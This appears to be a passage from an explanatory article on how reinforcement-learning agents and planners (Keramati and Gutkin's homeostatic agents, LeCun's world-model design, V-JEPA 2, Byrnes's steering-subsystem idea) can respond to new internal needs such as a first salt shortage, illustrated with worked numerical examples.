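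They prove that, if later rewards count for less, an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points. Suppose an agent can go from level 4 to level 10 through either 7 or 1. Through 7, it earns 27 and then 9. Through 1, it loses 45 and then earns 81. Both routes total 36, so an agent that does not discount has no reason to prefer the safer one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 35.1 and 27.9, so the agent goes through 7.

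The reward has to arrive before the body has digested anything, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal estimates K from taste, using learned or inherited associations. This would explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that put the same amount directly into the stomach. The estimate can also be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes as if it will relieve hunger but does not. A robot rewarded on sight of a charger could similarly be rewarded for finding a broken one.

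### Why the agent has to sense its own level

If eating earns 27 at energy level 4 and −3 at level 9, an agent that can see food but not its own energy level cannot tell the two cases apart. If it meets both levels equally often, temporal-difference learning settles on the average, 12, and the agent eats at both. A network that also takes the energy level as an input can learn a separate value for each level. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let their agents learn over combinations of external situation and internal state.

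The gauge reading also has to be accurate. An agent at level 4 whose gauge shows 9 will turn down food worth 27. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, mentions a similar proposal, in which changes to an agent's representation of its internal state lead it to avoid experiences that would otherwise be rewarding.

Sensing the level also lets an agent act before a need arises. Animals that repeatedly receive alcohol after a distinctive cue learn to raise their body temperature when the cue appears, which offsets the drop that alcohol causes. When the cue was then given without alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because a small early rise in temperature prevented a larger deviation later. They argue that Zhang and colleagues' factor κ cannot explain this, since the animal's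 temperature is still normal when the cue appears and it has no current need that would amplify the cue's value. A robot that charged fully before a long trip would show the same foresight.

### Deep networks with a body to maintain

Keramati and Gutkin worked with small simulations, and later researchers gave the internal levels to neural networks as inputs. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes an agent whose policy depends on its internal state and its surroundings. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent guided only by its internal signals explored an unfamiliar environment and learned where its resources were.

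Naoto Yoshida, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi used reinforcement learning for homeostasis to produce integrated behaviour in a robot. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to feeding over long periods, where an agent may have to accept a small loss now, such as the effort of a walk, to avoid a larger shortage later.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) uses a network with memory and a reward proportional to the fall in drive. Its agents are meant to have vulnerable bodies, so that a worsening internal state makes it harder for an agent to look after itself. A serious shortage then changes both what the agent wants and what it can do, which matters for training. An agent that has only practised while healthy may value food correctly but still die on the way to it, because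 a route that works at level 8 may be too long at level 2.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the network receives the agent's own internal state and, in one condition, a partner's as well. Sensing a level does not by itself create a need. The agent's own hunger changes what food is worth to it. A partner's hunger may help the agent predict what the partner will do, but it gives the agent no motive to help unless it also affects the agent's own reward.

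*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a larger role for such readings, using estimates of internal state as the main source of reward and to control how the agent adapts. It contrasts this with curiosity and similar methods, which reward novelty regardless of the agent's condition. The proposal is conceptual, so it adds a research direction more than evidence.

An agent that keeps its levels steady has shown that it can pass the lowest grade of the revaluation test, provided that it stops learning and its level then changes to one it has experienced before. Stable levels alone do not show how it would act in its first shortage.

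### One network for all needs or one for each

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent with several needs does better with one network or with one for each need. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful near a different corner. It had four internal levels, each with a set point of 5, that started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Only the matching resource could raise each level. The agent learned during a single life of 30,000 steps.

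The single network learned from the combined drive. The modular agent had four networks, each of which learned from the drive for one level, and it chose the action with the highest total value across all four. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and every network received the nearby resources and all four levels as inputs. Like Reward Bases, the modular agent adds up separate values, but each of its networks takes the needs as inputs, and the sum is unweighted.

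The single network did better the longer it spent trying random actions at the start, up to 10,000 steps, the longest period tested. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that its networks explore for one another, because when the network for one need takes the agent to its own corner, the others learn what is there.

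Halfway through, they fixed the fourth level at 20, a value new to every network, and tracked the other three. The single network's control of those levels was badly disturbed and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent's control was almost unaffected. Because the two designs also learned from different reward formulas, this result does not prove that separate networks cope better with unfamiliar needs.

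Fixing the fourth level at 20 puts it 15 units from its set point, which adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root of the combined drive. Suppose another level is 2 units short and the remaining two are at their set points. Before the change, the single network's reward for restoring that level was 4. Afterwards it is √50,641 − √50,625, or about 0.04, while the separate networks still get 4. Since both designs kept learning after the change, the tiny rewards may account for much of the single network's trouble. A fairer comparison would train the single network on the sum of the four separate drives.

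In the experiment, all four separate networks received the unusual reading of 20. Three of them had never received any reward from that level, so they may have learned to ignore it. Ignoring it protects the other needs from an unfamiliar one, but does not help the network responsible for the unfamiliar need, and in the salt case that network's output is the one that matters.

A later paper from Dulberg's group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), also credits the modular design with better adaptation. It suggests that similar pressures may explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves". *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* offers some support from a different kind of task. It reports that single networks generalised worse than modular ones to new navigation tasks, even after ten times as much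 training. However, those modules did not correspond to needs, and their advantage came from a structure that suited the tasks.

### An input that never varied

A network can have an input for sodium shortage and still learn nothing from it. Take the simplest value function that could do the job:

V = a·salt + b·salt·need

Here salt is 1 if the cue predicts a dose of salt and 0 if not, and need is how far the agent is below its set point. The coefficient a is the value of salt to an agent with no shortage, and b is how much that value changes per unit of shortage. This form fits the worked example exactly. With n = 4 and m = 2, a gain of 3 at shortage d gives a reward of d² − (d − 3)² = 6d − 9, so a = −9 and b = 6. At a shortage of 6, the salt is worth 27.

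Learning changes each coefficient in proportion to the error and to the input that the coefficient multiplies:

a becomes a + α·error·salt

b becomes b + α·error·salt·need

The learning rate is α. If the agent was never short of salt during training, need was always 0, so every update to b was 0 and b kept its starting value, however long training lasted. The table shows the result when both coefficients start at 0 and the agent trains until its errors disappear.

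| Shortages met in training | Learned a | Learned b | Value of salt at a shortage of 6 (correct: 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Always 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −10.5 |
| Sometimes 0, sometimes 1 | −9 | 6 | 27 |

In the first row, the agent avoids the salt in its first shortage exactly as before. The second row is slightly worse because a constant shortage of 1 trains b, but a and b always change by the same amount, so the agent treats the shortage as part of the reason salt is bad. The input has to vary for the agent to separate the two effects.

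More data of the same kind would not help. In the first case, every value of b fits the training data perfectly, so the data cannot show whether b should be 6, 0 or −6. A different starting value for b could make the agent approach the salt, but only by luck. The penalty that researchers often add to keep coefficients small would push b towards 0, which amounts to assuming that sodium never matters.

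The agent's built-in drive function would rate the salt correctly, but it cannot help when the agent first sees the cue in a shortage. During training, the function produces a reward only after the agent receives an outcome. The agent has not yet tasted the salt in the shortage, so it has received no reward and can rely only on its learned network. Keramati and Gutkin make the same point about their own model, which has to experience an internal state to learn whether an action is good in that state.

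### Which needs training has to cover

In the third row of the table, two mild levels of need were enough to predict the value of salt in a severe shortage, but this depends on the assumption that value changes linearly with need. If the exponents were 6 and 2, the drive would be the cube of the distance. The value of the salt would then be −27 at no shortage and −7 at a shortage of 1. A straight line through those points gives 93 at a shortage of 6, where the correct value is 189. The agent would still approach the salt, but it might undervalue it relative to something else.

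Small errors also grow outside the training range. If the agent learned from shortages of 0 and 1, an error of 1 in its estimate at 1 would become an error of 6 at 6. If it learned from shortages of 0 and 10, an error of 1 at 10 would shrink to 0.6 at 6. A few severe shortages in training can therefore be more useful than many mild ones, at least when the relation is simple.

A larger network's estimates don't have to continue in a straight line outside the training range. A common building block outputs 0 until its input passes a threshold and then rises steadily. Suppose one such unit responds only to shortages above 1, and its output is multiplied by a random starting weight of −6. During training on shortages of 0 and 1, the unit outputs 0, so it causes no errors and training doesn't change its weight. At a shortage of 6, it outputs 5 and subtracts 30 from an otherwise correct estimate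 of 27. The agent then values the salt at −3 and avoids it.

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, observe that this kind of generalisation relies on a network's ability to interpolate between examples. The goal experiments are consistent with this. Schaul and colleagues' network did well when the training goals were a random half of the maze, because every new goal was close to goals it had trained on. But when they trained a network on goals in three rooms and tested it on goals in a fourth, it scored about 24%, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the best possible behaviour scores 100%.

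Even that partial success depended on the network's earlier experience of the fourth room as a location, though never as a goal. The network used the same features to represent locations and goals, so what it had learned about the room as a location could help when the room became a goal. A rat facing its first sodium shortage has no comparable experience of a low sodium level in another role.

A competent agent may also avoid experience that it would later need. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 30 units from their set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. One agent never went beyond 40 units in a million steps, and the furthest any of 100,000 agents went in 1,500 steps was 61 units. Staying within this range is good for safety, but it meant the agents learned nothing about levels further out. If an accident put one of them 70 units from its set point, its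 stored values for both actions would still be their initial zeros, so it would be as likely to move further away as to move back.

One remedy is to starve the agent during training, which is easy in simulation. A gentler option may be to relabel past episodes. If the agent records how much salt it received, the drive function can calculate what that salt would have been worth at any other level. An episode in which a gain of 3 at the set point gave a reward of −9 could be stored again with a shortage of 6 and a reward of 27, which would train b without the agent ever having been short of salt. This is valid only if everything else in the episode would have happened the same way, so it would be less reliable for an agent with a vulnerable body. The designer also has to anticipate which needs to include in the relabelled episodes.

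Keramati and Gutkin describe another version of their agent that does not need b. It learns to predict the outcome K, and to make a choice it puts that prediction and its present level into the drive function. In its first shortage, at level 4, it would predict a gain of 3 from the salt cue and calculate a reward of 27, although salt had only ever given it a reward of −9.

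## Planning with a learned world model and a built-in cost

Keramati and Gutkin's predicting agent can easily work out what salt is worth when its choice leads directly to the salt. When the salt is several actions away, the agent has to predict where each sequence of actions leads before it can evaluate the result.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a complete design for an agent that plans with a learned world model and a built-in cost. He presented it as a vision for future research, not a working system.

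### Fixed costs and a trainable critic

LeCun's agent minimises cost instead of maximising reward, so a low or negative number is good. Its world model predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. A cost module then rates each state s, whether real or imagined:

C(s) = Σ uᵢICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼTCⱼ(s)

Each ICᵢ is an intrinsic cost, a built-in measure of one way the state can be bad, such as a low battery or too much force on an arm. Training can't change these terms. LeCun considers this necessary to stop the agent's behaviour from drifting in a bad direction. Each TCⱼ is part of a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs. A module called the configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, and Byrnes similarly divides the brain into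 a part that learns and a part that evaluates by built-in rules.

A new need can affect the cost in two ways. If the state s includes the battery level, the fixed formula gives a higher cost when the level is low. Or the configurator can raise the weight uᵢ on the battery term. Including the level in the state is safer for a need the agent has never had, because the agent doesn't have to learn how much the need matters. A configurator that learned its settings from experience might leave the weight on sodium near zero during the agent's first sodium shortage. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary of the proposal, lists building and training the configurator among the unsolved problems.

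### One cycle of planning

Suppose a cleaning robot has two dirty rooms left. Its intrinsic cost is the number of dirty rooms plus a battery term, which is 0 at a charge of 5 or more and (5 − charge)² below that. Both terms have a weight of 1, and the robot has no critic yet.

The robot first turns its camera images and battery reading into a description of its current state. It proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state after each one. The cost module assigns a cost to each predicted state and adds up the costs. The robot looks for a sequence with a lower total cost, repeating these steps until it settles on one. It carries out only the first action (or the first few), observes the result and plans again. It also stores the states and their costs in memory to train the critic later.

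| Charge at the start | Plan | Predicted charge after each step | Predicted dirty rooms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Clean both rooms | 8, then 7 | 1, then 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Return to the charger | 8, then 10 | 2, then 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Clean both rooms | 3, then 2 | 1, then 0 | 14 |
| 4 | Return to the charger | 3, then 10 | 2, then 2 | 8 |

The robot cleans when its charge is 9 and returns to the charger when its charge is 4. It would return even if its battery had never been low before, as long as the world model predicted the charge correctly. It would then pass the highest grade of the revaluation test, using the kind of outcome prediction that Dayan and Berridge believe the salt result requires.

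Engineers call this repeated planning model-predictive control. Dawid and LeCun's lecture notes on the proposal, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), point out that the agent can calculate a plan's cost without trying it because it already has the cost function. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), a reusable world model lets an agent transfer between tasks without retraining. This is true of the cleaning robot, but its plans are only two steps long.

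### How stored values return

With four possible actions at each step, there are 64 sequences of three steps and 1,048,576 sequences of ten. Practical planners don't try every sequence, but they still tend to look only a few steps ahead and rely on a stored estimate for everything later. LeCun lists providing that estimate as one of the critic's purposes, since running the world model takes a lot of computation.

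The critic learns to forecast intrinsic cost from records in memory. In the simplest version, it takes a past state, predicts the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and adjusts to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded costs. If all the records date from before a shortage, the forecast will reflect conditions before the shortage.

Suppose the left path leads to salt in five steps and the right path leads to nothing. Tasting the salt has an intrinsic cost of 1 when the agent has enough sodium and −2 when it doesn't. The agent has always had enough, so its critic predicts a cost of 1 everywhere on the left path. The agent then runs short of sodium for the first time and plans three steps ahead.

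| Search | Predicted intrinsic cost on the left | Critic's forecast at the end | Total on the left | Total on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five steps | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

With a three-step search, the agent goes right. Its built-in cost would have rated the salt correctly, but the search stops two steps before the salt, so the plan depends on the critic's outdated estimate. If the agent had started three steps from the salt, it would have gone straight to it. The same agent can pass the revaluation test close to the salt and fail it further away. Rats showed a similar pattern when they responded to their current hunger at the food flap but not at the lever, though the reason may have been different.

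These totals use the critic only at the last predicted state. LeCun's formula includes the critic's forecast in the cost of every state, which makes the problem worse. In the five-step search, the four states before the salt would each add a cost of 1, so the total on the left would be 4 − 2 = 2. The agent would go right even though it had predicted the salt and rated it correctly.

Old values can also return as habits. LeCun's agent has only one world model, so it can plan for only one task at a time. To free the model for other tasks, the agent trains a policy to copy the results of its planning, and can then act without looking ahead. A policy copied from plans made when sodium was normal would still keep the agent away from salt when sodium was low. LeCun also suggests starting the agent's planning from the policy's proposal. If the search then makes only small changes to that proposal,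 the agent may never consider the left path.

Setting the critic's weight vⱼ to 0 during a shortage would remove the misleading forecast, but both paths would then score 0 in a three-step search and the agent would have no reason to go left. A better solution is to give the critic the need signal as an input and train it on many levels of need. As with relabelled episodes, the agent doesn't have to experience those levels, because LeCun's memory can store imagined states as well as real ones. The critic could learn from the built-in cost's rating of an imagined taste of salt during a shortage.

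The critic could also work like Reward Bases, by forecasting the amount of salt ahead and multiplying it by vⱼ, the current cost of each unit. In the example, vⱼ would change from 1 to −2, and the left path would score −2 with only a three-step search. The forecast would still depend on the agent's old policy, as in the junction example.

LeCun proposes avoiding long searches by planning at several levels of detail. A high-level planner would treat "go to the end of the left path" as a single step and pass it to a lower-level planner as a subgoal. The salt would then be one high-level step away, within the range of a three-step search.

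### A world model learned before any reward

A planner can consider salt only if its world model covers the places where salt is found. An agent that has spent its life looking for food may know little about those places. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem with Plan2Explore, an agent that learns its world model before it receives any reward.

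Plan2Explore trains five small networks to predict what the agent will see next. Their predictions differ where the agent has little experience, and the agent treats the size of the difference as a reward for exploring. It uses its world model to predict where the difference will be greatest, so it can head for unfamiliar situations it has not yet reached. With enough data, the predictions converge even for partly random events, because all the networks learn to predict the average. The agent therefore gets no lasting reward for watching something just because it is unpredictable.

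After this exploration, the agent receives a reward function. It uses the function to label its stored experiences, trains a network to predict reward from the world model's internal states, and trains a new policy and value function on imagined sequences. It can do this without acting in the environment again.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated body walk, with only images as input. It scored 564 on average, compared with 342 for an agent that collected its data by acting at random and 695 for Dreamer, which received the task's rewards throughout training. Plan2Explore therefore closed about 63% of the gap between the random agent and Dreamer. The results varied widely across tasks. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged body hop, 433 to 337, but scored 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged body walk.

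In another experiment, a Dreamer agent collected data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. On three new tasks, which involved running backward or flipping, using this data worked about as badly as random exploration. Plan2Explore did better on all three. An agent that learns its world model while pursuing one need may have the same problem when another need arises, even if its evaluator is perfect.

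Whether Plan2Explore passes the revaluation test depends on whether training in imagination counts as retraining. Under the strict definition, such training counts because it changes the agent's reward predictor, policy and value function after the agent receives the new reward. But the agent doesn't have to experience the new outcome first, and an observer who saw only its behaviour couldn't tell that it had retrained. Similarly, Robinson and Berridge's rats had a night between the injections and the test in the salt experiment, so their behaviour alone can't rule out some kind of overnight rehearsal.

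A robot that has to train a policy for a new need cannot act on that need until the training finishes, and the policy suits only that need. If the robot instead searched with an unchanged world model and a built-in cost, it could respond to each new need as it arose.

### Robot arms that plan towards a picture

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested planning of this kind on real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's name for a model that predicts a compressed description of what will happen instead of every pixel. The researchers first trained a network to produce such descriptions from more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how a robot arm's actions would change the descriptions. This second stage used no rewards and no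 labels showing what the robot was trying to do or whether it succeeded.

A person sets a task by giving the system a picture of the desired result. The cost of a plan is the difference between the description of that picture and the description the model predicts for the plan's outcome. The planner samples many actions, keeps those with the lowest cost, and samples again around them. After several rounds, it carries out the best action it has found, takes a new camera image, and starts again.

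Assran and colleagues ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy recorded robot actions. Each figure below is the average of ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
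| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action. A planner based on Cosmos, a model that generates video, took 4 minutes even though it evaluated a tenth as many samples. The Cosmos planner never completed a pick-and-place task.

Giving V-JEPA 2-AC a new goal picture changes what the robot pursues without changing any learned parameters, so in that respect the model does what the revaluation test requires. It has no critic, so it can't be misled by an outdated forecast, but it also has nothing to guide it beyond the end of its search, which was only one action ahead in the speed comparison. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers therefore did the long-range planning themselves. They supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the arm grasping the object and one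 of the object near its destination, and switched between the pictures after a fixed number of steps.

Like other goal-conditioned systems, V-JEPA 2-AC has no needs of its own, so if the robot's battery ran low, someone would have to give it a picture of the robot at its charger.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest successor, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC. It plans towards a single picture of the final result, including for pick-and-place tasks on a real arm, where success rates rose with model size. In simulation, only versions with at least 2 billion parameters could solve object-handling tasks in which the best first move did not bring the scene closer to the goal picture. Smaller versions often opened the gripper by accident and dropped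 the object.

### Errors in the forecast and in the cost

An agent that plans further ahead relies less on its critic and more on its world model. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions also became less accurate the further ahead it looked. They reduced the problem by training the model on its own predictions as well as on real observations, so it learned to continue from slightly wrong starting points. Zholus and colleagues did the same over longer sequences.

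Planning again after each action helps too. In one reaching task, the model gave the lowest cost to a movement about half as long as the correct one. The arm could still reach its target by covering the remaining distance with later movements.

Searching through many plans makes rare errors more harmful. Suppose 1,000 plans have a true cost of 5 and one has a true cost of 2. If the model wrongly gives 1% of the bad plans a cost of 1, ten of them look better than the good plan, and the planner chooses one of them. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 cm because the training data contained few larger ones. *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026) instead guides the search with a learned model of which actions are likely, given the present situation and the goal. This could cause trouble when the agent's needs change, because if the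 agent has always avoided salt, the search may leave out plans that approach it.

Planning can also go wrong when the world model predicts an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the cleaning robot's charger is free half the time, and the robot ends up with a charge of 10 if the charger is free and 2 if it is occupied. A model that makes a single prediction may predict 6, which has a battery cost of 0. The true average cost is 4.5, because a charge of 10 costs 0 and a charge of 2 costs 9. LeCun's design avoids this error by having the world model predict several possible futures, which the cost module can rate separately. RoboJEPA makes a single prediction. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, a JEPA that represents several futures has been verified only in theory and in toy experiments.

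A planner can fail even when its predictions are correct if its cost function scores them badly. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) provides evidence from a robot-arm environment, where a planner using V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Assran and colleagues' model, succeeded in 35.2% of attempts. A better predictor raised this to 58.3%, and the full Slot-JEPA system, which describes scenes in terms of objects, reached 86.1%. The V-JEPA 2.1 planner's cost did not reliably reflect the arm's distance from its goal even when it was calculated from real images, so prediction errors could not have been the only cause of the planner's failures.

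Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, address the same problem by reshaping the descriptions so that distances between them are more useful for planning. The descriptions may also leave out information needed to compute the cost. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls this "physical representation laziness" and reduces it by also training the network on physical measurements. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, similarly tie each description to the positions and movements of things in the scene. Their planner succeeded in 100%, 98% and 87% of attempts on three benchmark tasks, and the extra training improved results on all four tasks tested.

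For an agent with needs, those measurements would have to include its internal levels. RoboJEPA's network predicts only visual features. Depending on the robot, the system either calculates the arm's future position by adding the planned movement to its current position, or doesn't track it. Battery charge can't be calculated from movements alone, because it also depends on whether the robot reaches a working charger. A designer who added a built-in battery cost to RoboJEPA would also have to train the model to predict the charge, because the cost would depend on that prediction.

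## Byrnes's argument that a built-in evaluator can redirect a learning system

A designer who gives a robot a battery cost can decide which variable in its world model stands for charge, and train the model to predict it. A rat's genes can't specify which brain cells will represent a metal lever or the salt that follows it, because the rat learns its world model after birth. Yet something innate apparently gave the lever a new value. Steven Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that would explain this, and he thinks AI designers could use it too.

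### A part that learns and a part that steers

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, builds a predictive model of the world during the animal's life. The steering subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate rules, such as one that makes salt good when the body is short of sodium. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ideas that AI safety might take from neuroscience, Byrnes estimates that roughly 96% of the brain learns "from scratch".

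The learning subsystem generates thoughts. A thought, in this model, is everything in the rat's mind at one moment, including what it sees and feels, what it is doing and what it expects to happen. The steering subsystem has no direct access to the meaning of a thought. It relies on what Byrnes calls thought assessors, learned functions that each take in the whole thought and produce a single number.

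The largest assessor predicts valence, Byrnes's term for how strongly the brain favours or rejects the current thought. This assessor is the model's value function, and he suggests it may take up about a fifth of the extended striatum in rodents. Hundreds of smaller assessors, each taking up a tiny fraction of a percent, make "visceral predictions" about particular events in the body, such as nausea, salivation or the taste of salt.

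The visceral assessors learn by supervised learning, in which a system adjusts its output to match a correct answer. For salt, the tongue supplies the answer. When salt arrives, the salt assessor learns to give a high number for thoughts like the one the rat was just having. After 50 pairings, the sight of the lever produces a high number. The steering subsystem needs no information about levers, because a high number on the salt assessor's line always means that salt is coming.

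The steering subsystem combines these numbers with signals about the state of the body and sends back the actual valence. The rat acts on the thought if the valence is positive and drops it if the valence is negative. Because the subsystem evaluates the thought before the rat acts, a new need can change behaviour at once. An ordinary reward comes after the action and changes behaviour only through further learning.

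### Two routes to a new value

Byrnes argues that a change in a rat's needs can change its response to a thought in two ways. The first is through the valence predictor, which can learn that sugar water is especially good when the rat's thoughts include feelings of thirst. This is much like a network that takes the bodily state as an input, and it has the same weakness, because the predictor has no relevant experience to draw on the first time the rat faces a shortage.

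The successful rats in the sugar-water experiment took this route. Drinking while thirsty had trained their valence predictors, and learning about the lever later updated their world models. When they thought of pressing the lever and drinking during the test, the valence predictor rated the thought highly, the steering subsystem accepted the rating, and the rats pressed.

In the second route, the assessors' outputs don't change, so the lever produces the same prediction of imminent salt before and after the injections. The steering subsystem responds to that prediction with negative valence when the rat has enough sodium and positive valence when it doesn't. The rat doesn't need any experience of a shortage, so this route could pass the highest grade of the revaluation test.

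Byrnes gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the two routes might combine:

v = s·w(m) + (1 − s)·p

Here s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the salt prediction, w(m) is the innate worth of salt under need m, and p is the predicted valence, which is learned. The stronger the salt prediction, the more the result depends on the innate rule rather than on p. Suppose p is −1, w(m) is 2 in a salt shortage, and s halves with each step away from the salt.

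| Steps before the final cue | Strength of the salt prediction | Valence in a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.63 |

The valence is negative whenever s is below one third. The rat would go to the lever if the lever were right in front of it, but wouldn't start a longer trip to reach it. A planner whose search stops too early behaves similarly because it never predicts the salt, whereas this rat may expect the salt clearly while its evaluator receives only a faint signal.

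### Why salt and not sugar water

Neither the salt rats nor the untrained sugar-water rats had the experience that the first route requires, unless the salt rats had learned from earlier mild shortages, which Byrnes leaves open. He therefore explains the difference by the second route. The salt lever produced a strong prediction of salt, but the sugar-water lever didn't produce a strong prediction of drinking, because the rat still had to walk to the drink and open a flap. There, s was near 0, so the lever and the chain kept the values they had acquired when the rats were hungry.

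In a sense, the untrained rats' brains had everything needed for the right choice. The learning subsystem predicted sugar water, and the steering subsystem had a rule that made drinking good during thirst, but the prediction never reached that rule.

Byrnes treats the salt cue as having no delay, even though the lever appeared eight seconds before the squirt. The lever and its sound were still present when the salt arrived, so he thinks the rats generalised from the last moment of the cue to the first. This is plausible, because animals learn much more weakly when a signal ends even a few seconds before the outcome. But it means he treats eight seconds as no delay and a short walk as a long one. An experimenter could test his explanation by withdrawing the lever several seconds before each squirt during training. If Byrnes is right, rats trained this way should be less attracted to the lever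 when they later run short of salt.

The model also explains why the rats nibbled a lever that had never produced anything. Outside a laboratory, an animal that expects salt in its mouth is usually about to eat something salty, so the steering subsystem has good reason to favour whatever the animal is thinking of doing. In the experiment, the rats were attending to the lever. Byrnes gives the same explanation for Dickinson and Nicholas's rats, which pressed a lever when they were short of salt, whether or not it had ever produced any. Those rats had come to expect salt from the chamber itself.

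This could be a problem in a machine. An evaluator that approves a thought because a good outcome seems near may encourage an action that does nothing to cause it. A robot beside its charger that expects to be charged might be encouraged to do whatever it is considering at the time. A planner that compares the predicted results of different actions would be less prone to this mistake.

The rat evidence supports the general idea of an innate rule acting on learned predictions better than it supports Byrnes's particular mechanism. He accepts that the assessors for salt and for drinking may work differently, and *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes revaluation experiments as "annoyingly indirect" evidence about the brain. Wirsig and Grill's finding that rats could revalue salt without a neocortex is also hard to reconcile with his mechanism. The surgery would leave the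 striatum, where he places most of the assessors, but it would remove the part of the brain that he thinks generates most of the thoughts they assess.

### Dickinson and the watermelon

Byrnes illustrates how visceral predictions fade with a story Anthony Dickinson told about himself. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

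According to Byrnes, when Dickinson was far from any watermelon, the thought of it activated his valence predictor, which still rated it highly, but not the assessor that had learned to predict nausea. What the assessor had learned therefore couldn't influence his plan to get some. Seeing the fruit activated both the predictor and the assessor. Gagging then retrained the valence predictor, so Dickinson would not have set out for watermelon again.

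In January 2026, Byrnes added a correction saying he had oversimplified. After the gagging, even the thought of watermelon would presumably have made Dickinson's stomach churn, which suggests a visceral prediction can sometimes reach much further. He still believes valence predictions generally reach further than visceral ones.

He offers two possible explanations. The brain may have several nausea assessors with different sensitivities, and eating the watermelon may have allowed one set to train another. Or the assessors may have learned first from signals that only a real watermelon produces, such as its smell, and later from signals that imagination can also produce. Neither explanation has much evidence yet, and the story itself is one person's memory of a holiday. The second explanation is still useful for AI design because it implies that what an evaluator can respond to depends on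 which of the system's internal signals its assessors can use. An assessor trained only on camera images of a charger might not respond to a plan to find one. If it also had access to the planner's internal description of the charger, it might respond while the agent was still on the other side of the building.

Habits create a different obstacle. Byrnes regards them as thoughts that contain an action but leave out its consequence, whereas Dayan and Berridge regard them as a separate kind of control. A person who has often walked to a shelf for sweets may start walking there without thinking of the sweets. An assessor then has no basis for predicting sweetness, so a built-in rule about sweetness can't revalue the walk.

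### The argument for AI

Byrnes does not set out his argument for AI as formal premises, but it amounts to this:

1. Designers can build a system that learns its own world model, even if they don't know in advance how the model will represent things.
2. Using sensors whose meaning they do know, they can train assessors to detect when the system is expecting a particular outcome.
3. They can write a fixed rule that turns the assessors' outputs and a need signal into approval or disapproval of the system's current plan.
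4. The system acts on plans that the rule approves and drops those it disapproves.

Therefore, a change in the need signal, or in the rule, can redirect what the system pursues without retraining it.

The salt rats are evidence that a system can satisfy all four premises at once for at least one outcome, but they don't show that a system could do so for every outcome a designer might choose. The conclusion also depends on premise 4, which doesn't hold in standard training, where the rule only supplies rewards for later learning.

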